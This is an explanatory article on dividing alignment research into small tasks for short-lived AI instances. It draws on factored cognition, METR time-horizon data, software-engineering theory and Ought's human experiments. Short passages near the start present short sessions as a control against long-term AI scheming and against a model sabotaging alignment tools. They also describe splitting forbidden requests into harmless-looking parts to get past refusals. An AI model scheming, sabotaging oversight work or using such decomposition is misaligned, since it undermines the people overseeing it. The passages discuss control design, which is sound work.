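# Can alignment research be divided into small tasks for short-lived AI instances?

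## What does it mean to divide research among short-lived AI instances, and why do it?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. One researcher might test for deception by setting up a situation in which a model could gain something by lying, running the model through it a few hundred times and counting the lies. Another might work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain why it behaves as it does. He might look for the components that make a model refuse a dangerous request, then switch them off to see whether the refusals stop. A third might consider whether a training method that works on present models would still work on a far more capable system. Because nobody has built that system, this researcher produces an argument rather than an experimental result, and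 other people have to judge how good it is.

AI models now do some alignment research, and the people who use them have to decide how to assign it. A running copy of a model, called an instance, works from its context, which contains the instructions, files and results available to it and its own earlier steps. The instance ends when its task or session does, and anything it did not write down is lost. One proposal is to split a research project into small, self-contained tasks that an instance can do well without knowing about the larger project. Each task goes to a fresh instance that ends soon afterwards, and the project gets its depth from the number of instances instead of from one long-running researcher.

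### Scope, life, context and number

The proposal combines four properties that people often confuse: each instance has a narrow scope, a short life and little context, and many instances work in parallel. A system can have any one of these without the others. For example, an agent's only job might be to watch a single training run for three weeks and raise an alarm if it goes wrong. Its scope is narrow, but it runs for a long time, and by the end its context may hold the whole history of the run. Another instance might get a laboratory's entire archive of results and twenty minutes to recommend next year's research. Its life is short, but it has a broad scope and a lot of context.

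A task can require little context and still take a long time. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures what AI agents can do. Its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the worker on its tasks, human or AI, to a new hire or freelance contractor with no prior knowledge of the project. Some of the tasks still take such a person many hours. METR also runs each agent six times on every task. Those runs can go in parallel, but they don't divide the work, since each run covers the whole task. A chain of short-lived instances divides the work without running in parallel. One instance works for half an hour, writes notes and ends, and its successor starts from the notes.

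The distinction matters most when a divided project fails. The bad result may look the same whether the team ran out of time or its brief left something out, but the first problem calls for longer sessions and the second for a better brief.

### Why anyone would want it

Most of the reasons concern trust. A supervisor can read a short piece of work from beginning to end, but can hardly do that with three weeks of an agent's activity. Ought, a non-profit whose main project was dividing up thinking, argued for inspection in a May 2018 talk. It said that developers who train a system on its results alone can observe what it achieves, but not what it is trying to do. If the system works by steps that people endorse, a bad outcome can only happen through a sequence of endorsed steps. Ought thought this was far from a guarantee, but a much better place to start. Its later *Factored Cognition* tutorial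 called systems "process-based" if people supervise their reasoning steps directly, and "outcome-based" if people supervise them through final results.

Keeping instances short-lived is also meant to guard against long-term scheming, since a scheme that takes weeks needs something that persists for weeks. If each instance stops after 15 minutes and passes on only what it wrote down, no single instance carries out a plan that long.

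Developers could also divide research into small tasks to hide its purpose from a model they do not trust. People who want forbidden help from a language model sometimes do the same thing, splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, none of which reveals the purpose. Suppose developers need software that screens AI output for manipulation before any human reads it. A model disposed to sabotage alignment research would have reason to undermine the program if it could tell what the program was for. A request for one file-handling routine need not reveal that purpose.

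Finally, the work runs in parallel. METR's evaluation of a single model comes to about 1,000 separate runs, and by METR's reckoning they should all finish in about a day. (In practice things break and people have to review suspicious runs, so the whole exercise typically takes at least one to two weeks.)

### Factored cognition

The research programme behind the proposal started with human workers. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's home page, opens with a thought experiment about what a person can find out in fifteen minutes with a computer. She can look up facts, calculate and weigh a few considerations, but she cannot learn enough of an unfamiliar branch of physics to answer a question about it. In the next step, she can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy is as capable and motivated as she is and has its own fifteen minutes, but the copies run so fast that she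 gets their answers at once. Each copy then gets 100 assistants too, and so on.

Three levels of delegation, with each worker delegating to 100 others, involve 1 + 100 + 100² + 100³ workers, or about a million. Together they spend some 250,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person, though nobody works for longer than 15 minutes. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that such a group can do hard thinking, with each worker solving a small subtask with little context. In notes to the 2018 talk, Ought preferred to call it the research question of whether, and how, complex cognitive tasks break down into relatively small pieces that each make sense. Ought added that a positive answer would not by itself align anything, because somebody would still have to use it to train an aligned system.

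In Ought's design, each worker gets a "workspace" with one question. She can answer it, write notes on a scratchpad, or send sub-questions to other workers, dividing a fixed budget among them. The workspaces share nothing except these questions and answers. A question can include a pointer to something large, such as a novel, and the worker can open the parts she needs. Each worker therefore starts with little context but may have access to much more. Ought also pointed out that a tree of workspaces can carry out any algorithm, so if the method fails on some problem, the reason must be that people working in short sessions could not find the right algorithm.

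The thought experiment belongs to a plan for training AI called iterated amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then on Ought's board. A system that only imitates people would seem to be limited to human ability, and the plan offers a way past that limit. In the first step, amplification, a person answers questions with the help of copies, which makes the answers better but slower. In the second, distillation, developers train a model to quickly give the answers the whole group would have given. Copies of that model then serve as the assistants in the next round. Without distillation, a tree in which every worker consults two others has on the order of 2ⁿ workers after n steps, which soon becomes impractical. With distillation, each round needs only a small group (three in Ought's illustration), and the model produced after n rounds would approximate the full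 tree. Ought warned that simply imitating the answers would not be enough, and that distillation in complex subjects needed much better machine learning than existed in 2018.

This plan explains the interest in fifteen-minute pieces, because it requires records of people's thinking that a model can learn from. A researcher who has spent a year on a problem acts on hunches and half-remembered failures that no record contains, so a model trained on her actions would not learn the reasons for them. In a short, isolated workspace, the record contains nearly all the information the worker had about the problem. Ought could therefore treat the worker as a function from what is on the page to the next action, and such pairs of page and action are ordinary training data. The pairs are also easy to collect, because each action takes a few minutes at most, different people can supply different actions,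 and a program can reuse an earlier action when the same page appears again.

### How short do the pieces have to be?

Developers no longer have to record people in workspaces to get a model that does research tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, the gains in coding and mathematics have come from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on problems whose solutions a computer can check. For some years, a simpler reason to keep the tasks short was that models could not manage long ones.

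METR's time horizon puts a figure on this limit. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. With the usual logarithmic scale for time, the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a human expert time t is

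p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of a task and not the time an agent can run; on tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. A task must also be a coherent unit that does not fall trivially into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems make a one-hour task done a thousand times, on METR's definition, whereas debugging a complex system may be a long task, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The horizon is thus a measure of how large an *undivided* piece a model can take on.

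That size has grown a great deal. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the best models could do some tasks that take an expert hours, but were reliable only on tasks that take an expert up to a few minutes. The horizon was then doubling about every seven months. By May 2026 it was 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models fail.

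METR has since added longer tasks and published the new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and time horizons are imprecise in any case. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would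 shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Even with that much slack, a model that can take on a day's programming no longer needs the work divided into 15-minute tasks, provided the work is well specified and the result can be checked. Dividing it that finely may not make the model much more reliable either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but climbs steadily beyond that. If pieces of a project behave like METR's tasks, cutting a five-hour job into half-hour pieces should raise the success rate of each piece considerably, but cutting those into three-minute pieces should add little.

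The word "choice" needs some qualification for real research, which is less tidy than METR's original tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, responded to the excitement over Mythos Preview by arguing that 50% success is a low bar and that the chart covers only software tasks. Company figures partly support him. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used an 80% success threshold instead of 50% and estimated task lengths of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, the latter after an upward adjustment for ambiguous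 tasks and faulty tools.

Sixteen minutes is almost exactly the time Ought allowed for a workspace. By Naam's figures, a laboratory that wants AI instances to succeed four times in five without human intervention would still have to divide its work into tasks of about that length. A laboratory that can recognise failures and try again may be able to assign tasks of several hours. Failures are harder to recognise in work that calls for judgement, and models are also weaker at such work. METR's November tests included designing new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed ones useful.

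Ought originally asked whether factored cognition can match what one person achieves by working over time, on essentially all important tasks. It later tried this with human participants, and AI agents have since run their own alignment experiments. Nobody needs a single yes or no answer for all tasks, and it is easier to test how much is lost by dividing the work. In such a test, one instance would work on a research problem for as long as the problem requires, with the whole project in its context. A group of short-lived instances would get the same problem and the same total computation, but each could work for at most eight hours, one hour or fifteen minutes, and would start with the full project notes, a one-page brief or only its own subtask. The comparison would show how much worse the results are, how much longer the project takes, how much extra computation would restore the quality,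 and how these differences vary between kinds of research.

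## What decides whether a piece of research can be split off?

Part of the answer to such a comparison follows from arithmetic. Another part comes from work on how complex systems, computer programs and teams divide, most of it written long before anyone could assign research to an AI model.

### Parts that barely affect one another

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, considered when a scientist can study one part of a complex system and ignore the rest. He described a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then a few hours later the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature.

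Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them "in only an aggregate way" in the long run. Once the temperature has evened out across the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change.

Mathematically, the heat flow can be described by a table of numbers rᵢⱼ, each giving the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. If the table lists the cubicles room by room, the large numbers fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small ε. For a research project, rᵢⱼ could stand for how much the result of step i changes the right way to do step j. The project divides well if a planner can group the steps so that only small numbers remain outside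 the blocks. An instance can then work on one block, and the instances working on other blocks need only a short summary of its results, perhaps a number or a paragraph, equivalent to the thermometer reading for a room.

Simon warned that near-decomposability is a strong property that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have. He thought it was common in nature because complex things form much faster when their parts are stable. He imagined two watchmakers who assemble watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. The first builds units of ten parts that hold together when he puts them down, while the second's unfinished watch falls apart at every call. If there is a 1% chance of a call while adding each part, Simon estimated, the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (Counting every part he handles gives a figure closer to 2,000.)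 An AI instance whose session ends is like a watchmaker interrupted by a call. Its successor can build on a table of results or code that passes its tests, but probably not on a half-formed suspicion.

Even a project that divides well can be split in the wrong places. David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program. The program takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and lists all the resulting versions alphabetically. Most programmers would write one module for each step: input, shifting, alphabetising and output. All of these modules depend on how the computer stores the lines, so changing the storage format means changing every module. In Parnas's alternative, only one module depends on the format, and the others call it to get the characters they need, so the same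 change affects only that module.

Parnas concluded that planners should list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and give each module one to hide from the rest, rather than start from a flowchart of the steps. The finished program may be identical either way, but with Parnas's method each programmer needs to know less about the others' work. Programmers can also start sooner, because they need to agree only on the names and inputs of a few functions instead of designing shared tables together.

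The obvious way to divide research is into stages, as Agent Laboratory, an AI research assistant, does with literature review, experiments and report writing. But if a team measuring deception divides its work this way and then changes its definition of a lie, it has to revise the test scenarios, the scoring, the statistics and the claims in the report. Following Parnas, the team would instead make one instance responsible for the definition and the scoring code, and the others would get scores from it. This protects the project from a change the planner foresaw, but research also produces changes that nobody foresaw.

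### The cost of starting afresh

*The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), a book about large software projects such as IBM's OS/360, argues that people and months are interchangeable only if the workers don't need to communicate, as in reaping wheat. Otherwise, a larger team has two kinds of extra work. Every new worker has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, and this training can't be divided among several people. Workers may also have to coordinate in pairs, and n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three workers, 6 for four and 4,950 for a hundred. If 100 instances communicate only with an orchestrator (the agent or person who sets the subtasks and combines the results), there are only 100 links, but every brief and report passes through the orchestrator.

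Employees go through the training once. Short-lived instances repeat it in every session, and the cost is easy to calculate. Suppose a project needs W hours of useful work. Each instance runs for L hours and spends h of them reading in and writing out, which leaves L − h hours for the work itself. The project therefore takes W/(L − h) instances, and the total time they run is

T = W·L / (L − h)

If a project needs 40 hours of useful work and each handoff takes 20 minutes, eight-hour instances need about 42 hours in total, one-hour instances need 60, and half-hour instances need 120. Instances that run for only 20 minutes make no progress. To keep the extra time to 10%, each instance must run eleven times as long as the handoff, or 3 hours and 40 minutes in this case.

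The handoff also tends to get longer, because each instance adds to the record that its successors have to read. Suppose it takes 20 minutes at first and one minute more for every hour of useful work already done. A chain of eight-hour instances completes the 40 hours of work in about 44 hours. One-hour instances complete half of it in about 41 sessions and 90% in about 137, but they never finish, because after 40 hours of useful work the handoff would fill the whole session. If sessions last L hours and the handoff starts at h₀ hours and grows by c hours for every useful hour, the chain's useful work can never exceed (L − h₀)/c hours.

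Longer sessions only postpone this limit. Each instance could instead read only the part of the record that concerns its task, or a summary of fixed length. The more the project resembles Simon's building, the less it loses by this. If the other parts matter only in aggregate, a summary is enough. Developers could also copy an instance that has already read everything, but the copies would start with all the context that the proposal was meant to withhold.

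### Work that has to happen in order

Adding instances does not speed up work in which each step depends on the one before. Amdahl (1967) made this point about computers with many processors. About 40% of executed instructions were housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential. He thought engineers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so parallel processing could raise speed by only five to seven times.

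Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the law named after him takes one line to derive. Let one worker need one unit of time for the whole project, and let s be the serial fraction, the share that must happen in order. N workers need s for that share and (1 − s)/N for the rest, so together they are faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 30% of the work must be done in sequence, ten instances are 2.7 times as fast as one, a hundred are 3.26 times as fast, and no number of instances can be more than 1/0.3, or 3.33, times as fast.

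Short sessions lower this figure further, because the serial part also loses time to handoffs. In the earlier example, 12 of the 40 useful hours would be serial, and one-hour instances with a fixed 20-minute handoff would need 18 hours to complete them. Another 42 instances working in parallel could do the remaining 28 hours of work in one hour. The project would take 19 hours, only about twice as fast as one instance working straight through.

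Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories worked on problems with serial fractions of 0.4% to 0.8%. Amdahl's law would limit 1,024 processors to a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 on such problems if their size were fixed. The group achieved more than 1,000 by enlarging the problems along with the machine. If only the parallel part grows, the speed-up on N processors is s + (1 − s)N, where s is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. For 100 instances and a 30% serial share, the speed-up is 70.3.

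Some alignment research can grow this way. A laboratory with 100 instances can test a finding on more models, with more prompts, in the same week. But Gustafson's reply does not help a laboratory that wants to understand one unexpected finding by Friday if each experiment depends on the result of the last.

### Errors, checks and copies

Long chains of work also accumulate errors. If a project has 100 necessary steps and each is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

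Toby Ord (2025) used METR's time-horizon data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Under this model, an hour-long task is as risky as six ten-minute tasks that all have to succeed, so dividing the work improves reliability only if someone checks the pieces and repeats the bad ones.

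A constant failure rate now looks doubtful. It implies that the task length an agent can manage 80% of the time is about a third of the length it can manage half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found the fraction to be between a sixth and a quarter. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports Ord's later conclusion that the failure rate falls during a task. Zhao shows that the success curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same pattern.

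If agents fail more often the further they get into a task, replacing them with fresh instances should help by itself. If they fail less often, replacing them loses the more reliable part of the session. Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to look for either pattern. Five frontier models in an earlier METR release showed signs of failing more often as they went on, but this relies on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its human times. Zhao thinks settling the question will take experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

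Checking makes a large difference whether the rate rises or falls. Suppose each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of failing, a checker catches every faulty step, and a second attempt fails independently of the first. Both attempts then fail on about one step in 10,000, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises from 37% to 99%. If the checker instead misses one fault in ten but never rejects good work, and instances repeat each step until it passes, the chance is about 90%.

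Voting can sometimes replace a checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had instances answer the same small question until one answer was k votes ahead. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million steps. The voting method was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. Each call to a small OpenAI model made one move, and its context held little more than the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

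Few research tasks are as easy to divide as the Tower of Hanoi. The position of the disks fits in a line of text, so handoffs take almost no effort. The researchers supplied the strategy, and a program could immediately check whether two answers matched. Voting also works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

That condition fails when copies of a model share a misconception. When Meyerson and colleagues ran their model twice on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. But on the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and discarding overlong or badly formatted answers reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored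 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Those were different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more on wrong answers when they have the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. Copies of one model share all three. Zhao, citing Nguyen and Fithian, reports that when METR ran a model several times on a task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if they were independent. If a tenth of the errors in the 100-step project come from misconceptions that every copy shares, the chance of success cannot rise above about 90%, however many copies vote. A computed test, a different kind of model or a person may catch errors that another copy would repeat.

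### Five questions about a research task

A planner who is thinking of splitting off a research task can ask five questions:

1. Can anyone state the subtask in advance? Parnas's modules allowed independent work only after someone had settled the decisions that affected several of them.
2. Is the result short? A long result adds to every later handoff, and a summary may leave out something that matters.
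3. Can someone check the result alone, without the rest of the project? If so, a failure costs one repetition. If not, the error goes into everything built on it.
4. Does the result change what should be done next? Each time it does, the serial fraction grows.
5. Does the task need knowledge nobody has written down? No brief can supply it. METR's staff noticed that agents struggled when they had to seek out relevant information, and also when they lacked clear feedback.

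*Project2Task* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated planner that covers much of this list. It turns a project brief into "contracts" for AI agents, each with an objective, inputs, expected outputs, a method of evaluation, boundaries and dependencies on other tasks. It also chooses whether to divide the work into parallel tasks, stages or a mix of the two. On ten project briefs, the papers that agents wrote from these contracts scored 7.15 on average for qualities such as coherence and coverage, against 4.58 for a baseline. The score fell to 6.48 when agents used the planner's second choice of division. These scores don't measure whether the papers' findings were correct. The planner also assumes that dependencies never run in a circle, so the results of a later task cannot lead to an earlier one being redone.

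### An easy case and a hard one

A hyperparameter sweep fits this assumption. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training a model, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. A sweep trains the model under many settings to see which works best. With five learning rates, four batch sizes and three random seeds, the planner can specify all 60 runs in advance. No run depends on another's result. Each returns a score and perhaps a training curve, which someone can check by repeating the run. Choosing a sensible range may take unwritten experience, but the planner uses that experience once, before the instances start.

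The settings may still interact. Simon described a safe with ten dials of 100 positions each, which takes about fifty billion billion tries to open by blind search. If each dial clicks at its correct position, a burglar can set them one at a time and needs only about 500 tries. Learning rate and batch size can't reliably be set one at a time, because the best learning rate for one batch size may be wrong for another. The sweep therefore has to cover combinations, which makes it larger, but each combination is still a separate run. If the team uses the first 60 scores to choose the next 60 settings, it adds a serial step between two parallel rounds.

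Finding out why an experiment gave a strange result is much harder to divide. Suppose a team trains a model to be more honest and then finds that it lies more often. The scoring code may have a bug, the test prompts may have changed, or the training may really have made the model less honest. Nobody can specify the whole investigation in advance, because each finding determines what to examine next. Brooks argued that debugging is sequential, so adding workers does not speed up many software tasks.

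The other answers also count against splitting off the work. An instance that inspects the scoring code might report only "no bug found" and leave out an odd transcript that may be the clue. A supervisor can hardly check such a report without repeating the search. The decisive fact may also be something one researcher remembers but never recorded, such as a colleague rebuilding the test set in the spring.

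Some parts of the investigation can be split off. Separate instances can repeat the experiment with new seeds, compare the old and new prompts, and rescore a sample of answers, all at the same time. If the cause is on the planner's initial list and acts alone, one round of these checks may find it. If two causes interact, each check may find nothing, and someone has to compare the details of several reports. Once that person has an explanation, they can usually predict what will happen when the team removes the suspected cause, and a fresh instance can run that test from a one-paragraph brief.

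## How well did people solve problems in short pieces without the full picture?

Ought began testing short sessions on people in 2018, years before AI agents could do such work. From September to November, programmers took turns working on mathematical puzzles in a relay. Each player had ten minutes, then left the notes and code for someone who had seen none of the earlier work. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, wanted to see how people would divide a problem when the software did not impose a division.

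### Ten minutes per programmer

The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player got the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. Later players continued from what was in the document and editor. The relay ended when someone found the right answer, which the website could check automatically.

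In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours between them and solved four. (Ought gave slightly different figures at the time: 98 people, 281 turns and about 47 hours.)

Solving four of 40 problems is a poor result, but the players had little time. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In the relay, each problem got 72 minutes on average, and every player spent part of that time reading. If reading took five of each player's ten minutes, the work would take twice as long under the handoff formula, so a 90-minute problem would need 18 players. Only 25 of the 40 problems had more than five players.

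Nobody ran a rigorous comparison with people solving the same problems alone. Most players worked on only a few problems, so they had little chance to get better at relaying. Some could not have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time, which makes it hard to tell which failures the ten-minute limit caused. The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

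The longest chain did not solve its problem, although it had more than four times the 90 minutes that a hard problem might take one person. Forty-one players spent nearly seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers, a puzzle about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made substantial progress, but their program had a bug. It kept a true-or-false entry for each digit, and one line set the entry for a number's first digit to false instead of true. The bug was still there when the last player finished, and it was probably why they didn't get the answer. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and a fairly complicated program within ten minutes, which was not enough time to check the whole program.

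One player later said that he sometimes opened the document to find ten pages on everything people had tried, with no clear next step, and that in a few cases reading took up his whole turn. He got furthest when someone had written down what to do next. For example, the solution to one problem about primes needed a fast primality test, a routine that quickly decides whether a number is prime. This was a self-contained subtask that another player had already identified, so he could write it in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

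Ought listed a few habits that seemed to help. Players could spend part of their turn restating the problem more simply for the next person, write tests for each subproblem, and keep a list of which tasks were ready to start and which were still too vague. A test on a smaller version of the puzzle might have exposed the bug that stopped the 41 players. But tidying up takes time, and on another problem several players used their turns to clean up the notes and work out what to do next. Players also needed several attempts before they focused on helping the next person rather than getting as far as possible themselves. Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial yet about which ways of dividing a problem work best.

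### Ninety seconds per question

Relay players had short sessions, but they could read everything their predecessors had left. People using Mosaic, Ought's software for trees of questions, had little context as well as little time. They saw only one workspace at a time, then moved on to an unrelated one.

Ought ran seven one-hour sessions at about the same time as the relay, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of them, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. The participants finished only a few, although Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

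These figures are better evidence of the drawbacks of dividing such questions than of whether it can be done. Ought wrote that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and doubted that the sessions had reached the difficult part.

The sessions changed how Ought wanted to run later ones. The 90-second limit made people frantic, which may have made the questions harder than they needed to be. Ought became more interested in giving people more time to think and limiting how much text went into and out of each workspace, for example to 400 characters. Human managers also found it harder to assign the workspaces than Ought had expected, and Ought could run proper group sessions only once a program did the scheduling.

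### Judging one step of an argument

In an experiment published in January 2020, Ought tested whether people can *check* work in pieces. Ought hoped that people who knew nothing about a subject would eventually be able to spot-check experts' arguments about it. If an argument was too long for any one person to judge, different people could each judge a single step.

In each trial, an expert (an Ought employee) read a full Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or at least 90% confident that it was false. Below this "root claim", the expert wrote several supporting subclaims, each with quotations from the review below it. A different expert, who had also read the review, completed this "claim tree" by adding quotations that undermined the argument,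 perhaps by showing that a supporting quotation was out of context.

Each judge saw one step. Some got the root claim, its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if every subclaim was true. Others got a single subclaim and estimated how likely it was given the quotations for and against it. A root claim passed only if every step in its tree looked valid.

At least four people judged each step. Ought took a percentile of their estimates and counted the step as valid if the result was above a threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. Using a low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges.

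Ought compared trees of three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it, and at depth 2 the tree also had subclaims. The analysis used 2,722 judgments of claims about roughly 50 reviews. About half of the claims were true. In the results below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims the judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims they classified correctly.

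| Depth of tree | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, and they chose correctly for 20 of 51 claims when Ought made them choose between true and false. Quotations clearly helped. Subclaims, which divide the argument into steps, may have added nothing, since judges at depth 2 accepted only one more true claim and one fewer false claim than judges at depth 1. Ought said its results did not show whether the two depths differ significantly. Some depth-2 judges also had the advantage of seeing more text, up to 600 characters compared with 400 at depth 1.

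The figures in the table also overstate how well the method works. Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. Anyone using the method in practice would have to choose them before knowing which claims were true. Choosing them afterward produced perfect precision and an accuracy slightly above one half even at depth 0, where the judges had no basis for judging the claims. At depth 2, the best choice was the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so a single very low judgment could get a claim rejected, even though an average tree received about 32 judgments. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59.

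The weakest-link rule also makes long arguments hard to accept. Depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average, and 42% of the true claims passed. If steps passed independently, each step in a true claim's tree had about an 81% chance of passing. At that rate, fewer than 2% of true claims would pass with 20 steps. Ought expected larger trees to do better because each step could be simpler, but the steps would have to be much simpler to make up for their greater number.

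### Evidence that does not fit in a quotation

One false claim, in simplified form, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations from the review, one calling the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the other describing "a movie about slumming brats". Someone who read only these lines could easily think the activists were teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as anyone who read the whole review could tell from several remarks, including one that a member of the group had graduated from college.

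The second expert knew all this but had only 200 characters for the rebuttal. A review might run to 5,000 characters, and the remarks about the activists' age were in different parts of it. Quoting the line about the graduate would show only that one member of the group had left high school. A slightly looser limit would not have helped here, though it would have for some other claims, where a 300-character quotation was enough.

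Ought described the pattern in terms of probability. Let S be the claim, q the supporting quotation and t the full text of the review. Then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

At the limits of these inequalities, the odds on the claim fall by a factor of 13.5, from 3 to 2 in favour (60%) to 9 to 1 against (10%). If each relevant remark in the review halves the odds, a judge who starts at 60% and sees one such remark in the rebuttal drops to 43%, which is close to undecided, and would need four to get below 10%. Asking more judges does not help, because they all see the same misleading selection.

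Quotations are even less useful for showing that evidence is missing. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and that he was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Judges found this convincing. In fact, he was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims connected his excitement to its politics. The second expert saw this gap but could reply only with quotations from the review, so he or she had no way to point it out.

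The same difficulty led judges to reject true claims. One film reviewer spends a paragraph on the small humiliations the heroine puts up with, from a racist at the nursing home where she works to a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her new book. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but hardly any of that comes across in a single sentence, and the reviewer never says outright that the film is good.

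Better preparation would have prevented some of the mistakes. Ought examined nine false claims that passed and twelve true claims that failed, using the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. Errors by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed substantially to eight of the twelve rejections, and indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six. Of the nine false claims that passed, eight had missing evidence that judges overlooked, and eight had steps that were still too complicated. Rebuttals in the experts' own words might have dealt with the Chinese example, and perhaps with the activists too, since an expert could have written that they were in their twenties. But the judge would then have had to trust the expert's summary of a text the judge had not read.

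### When someone else chooses the pieces

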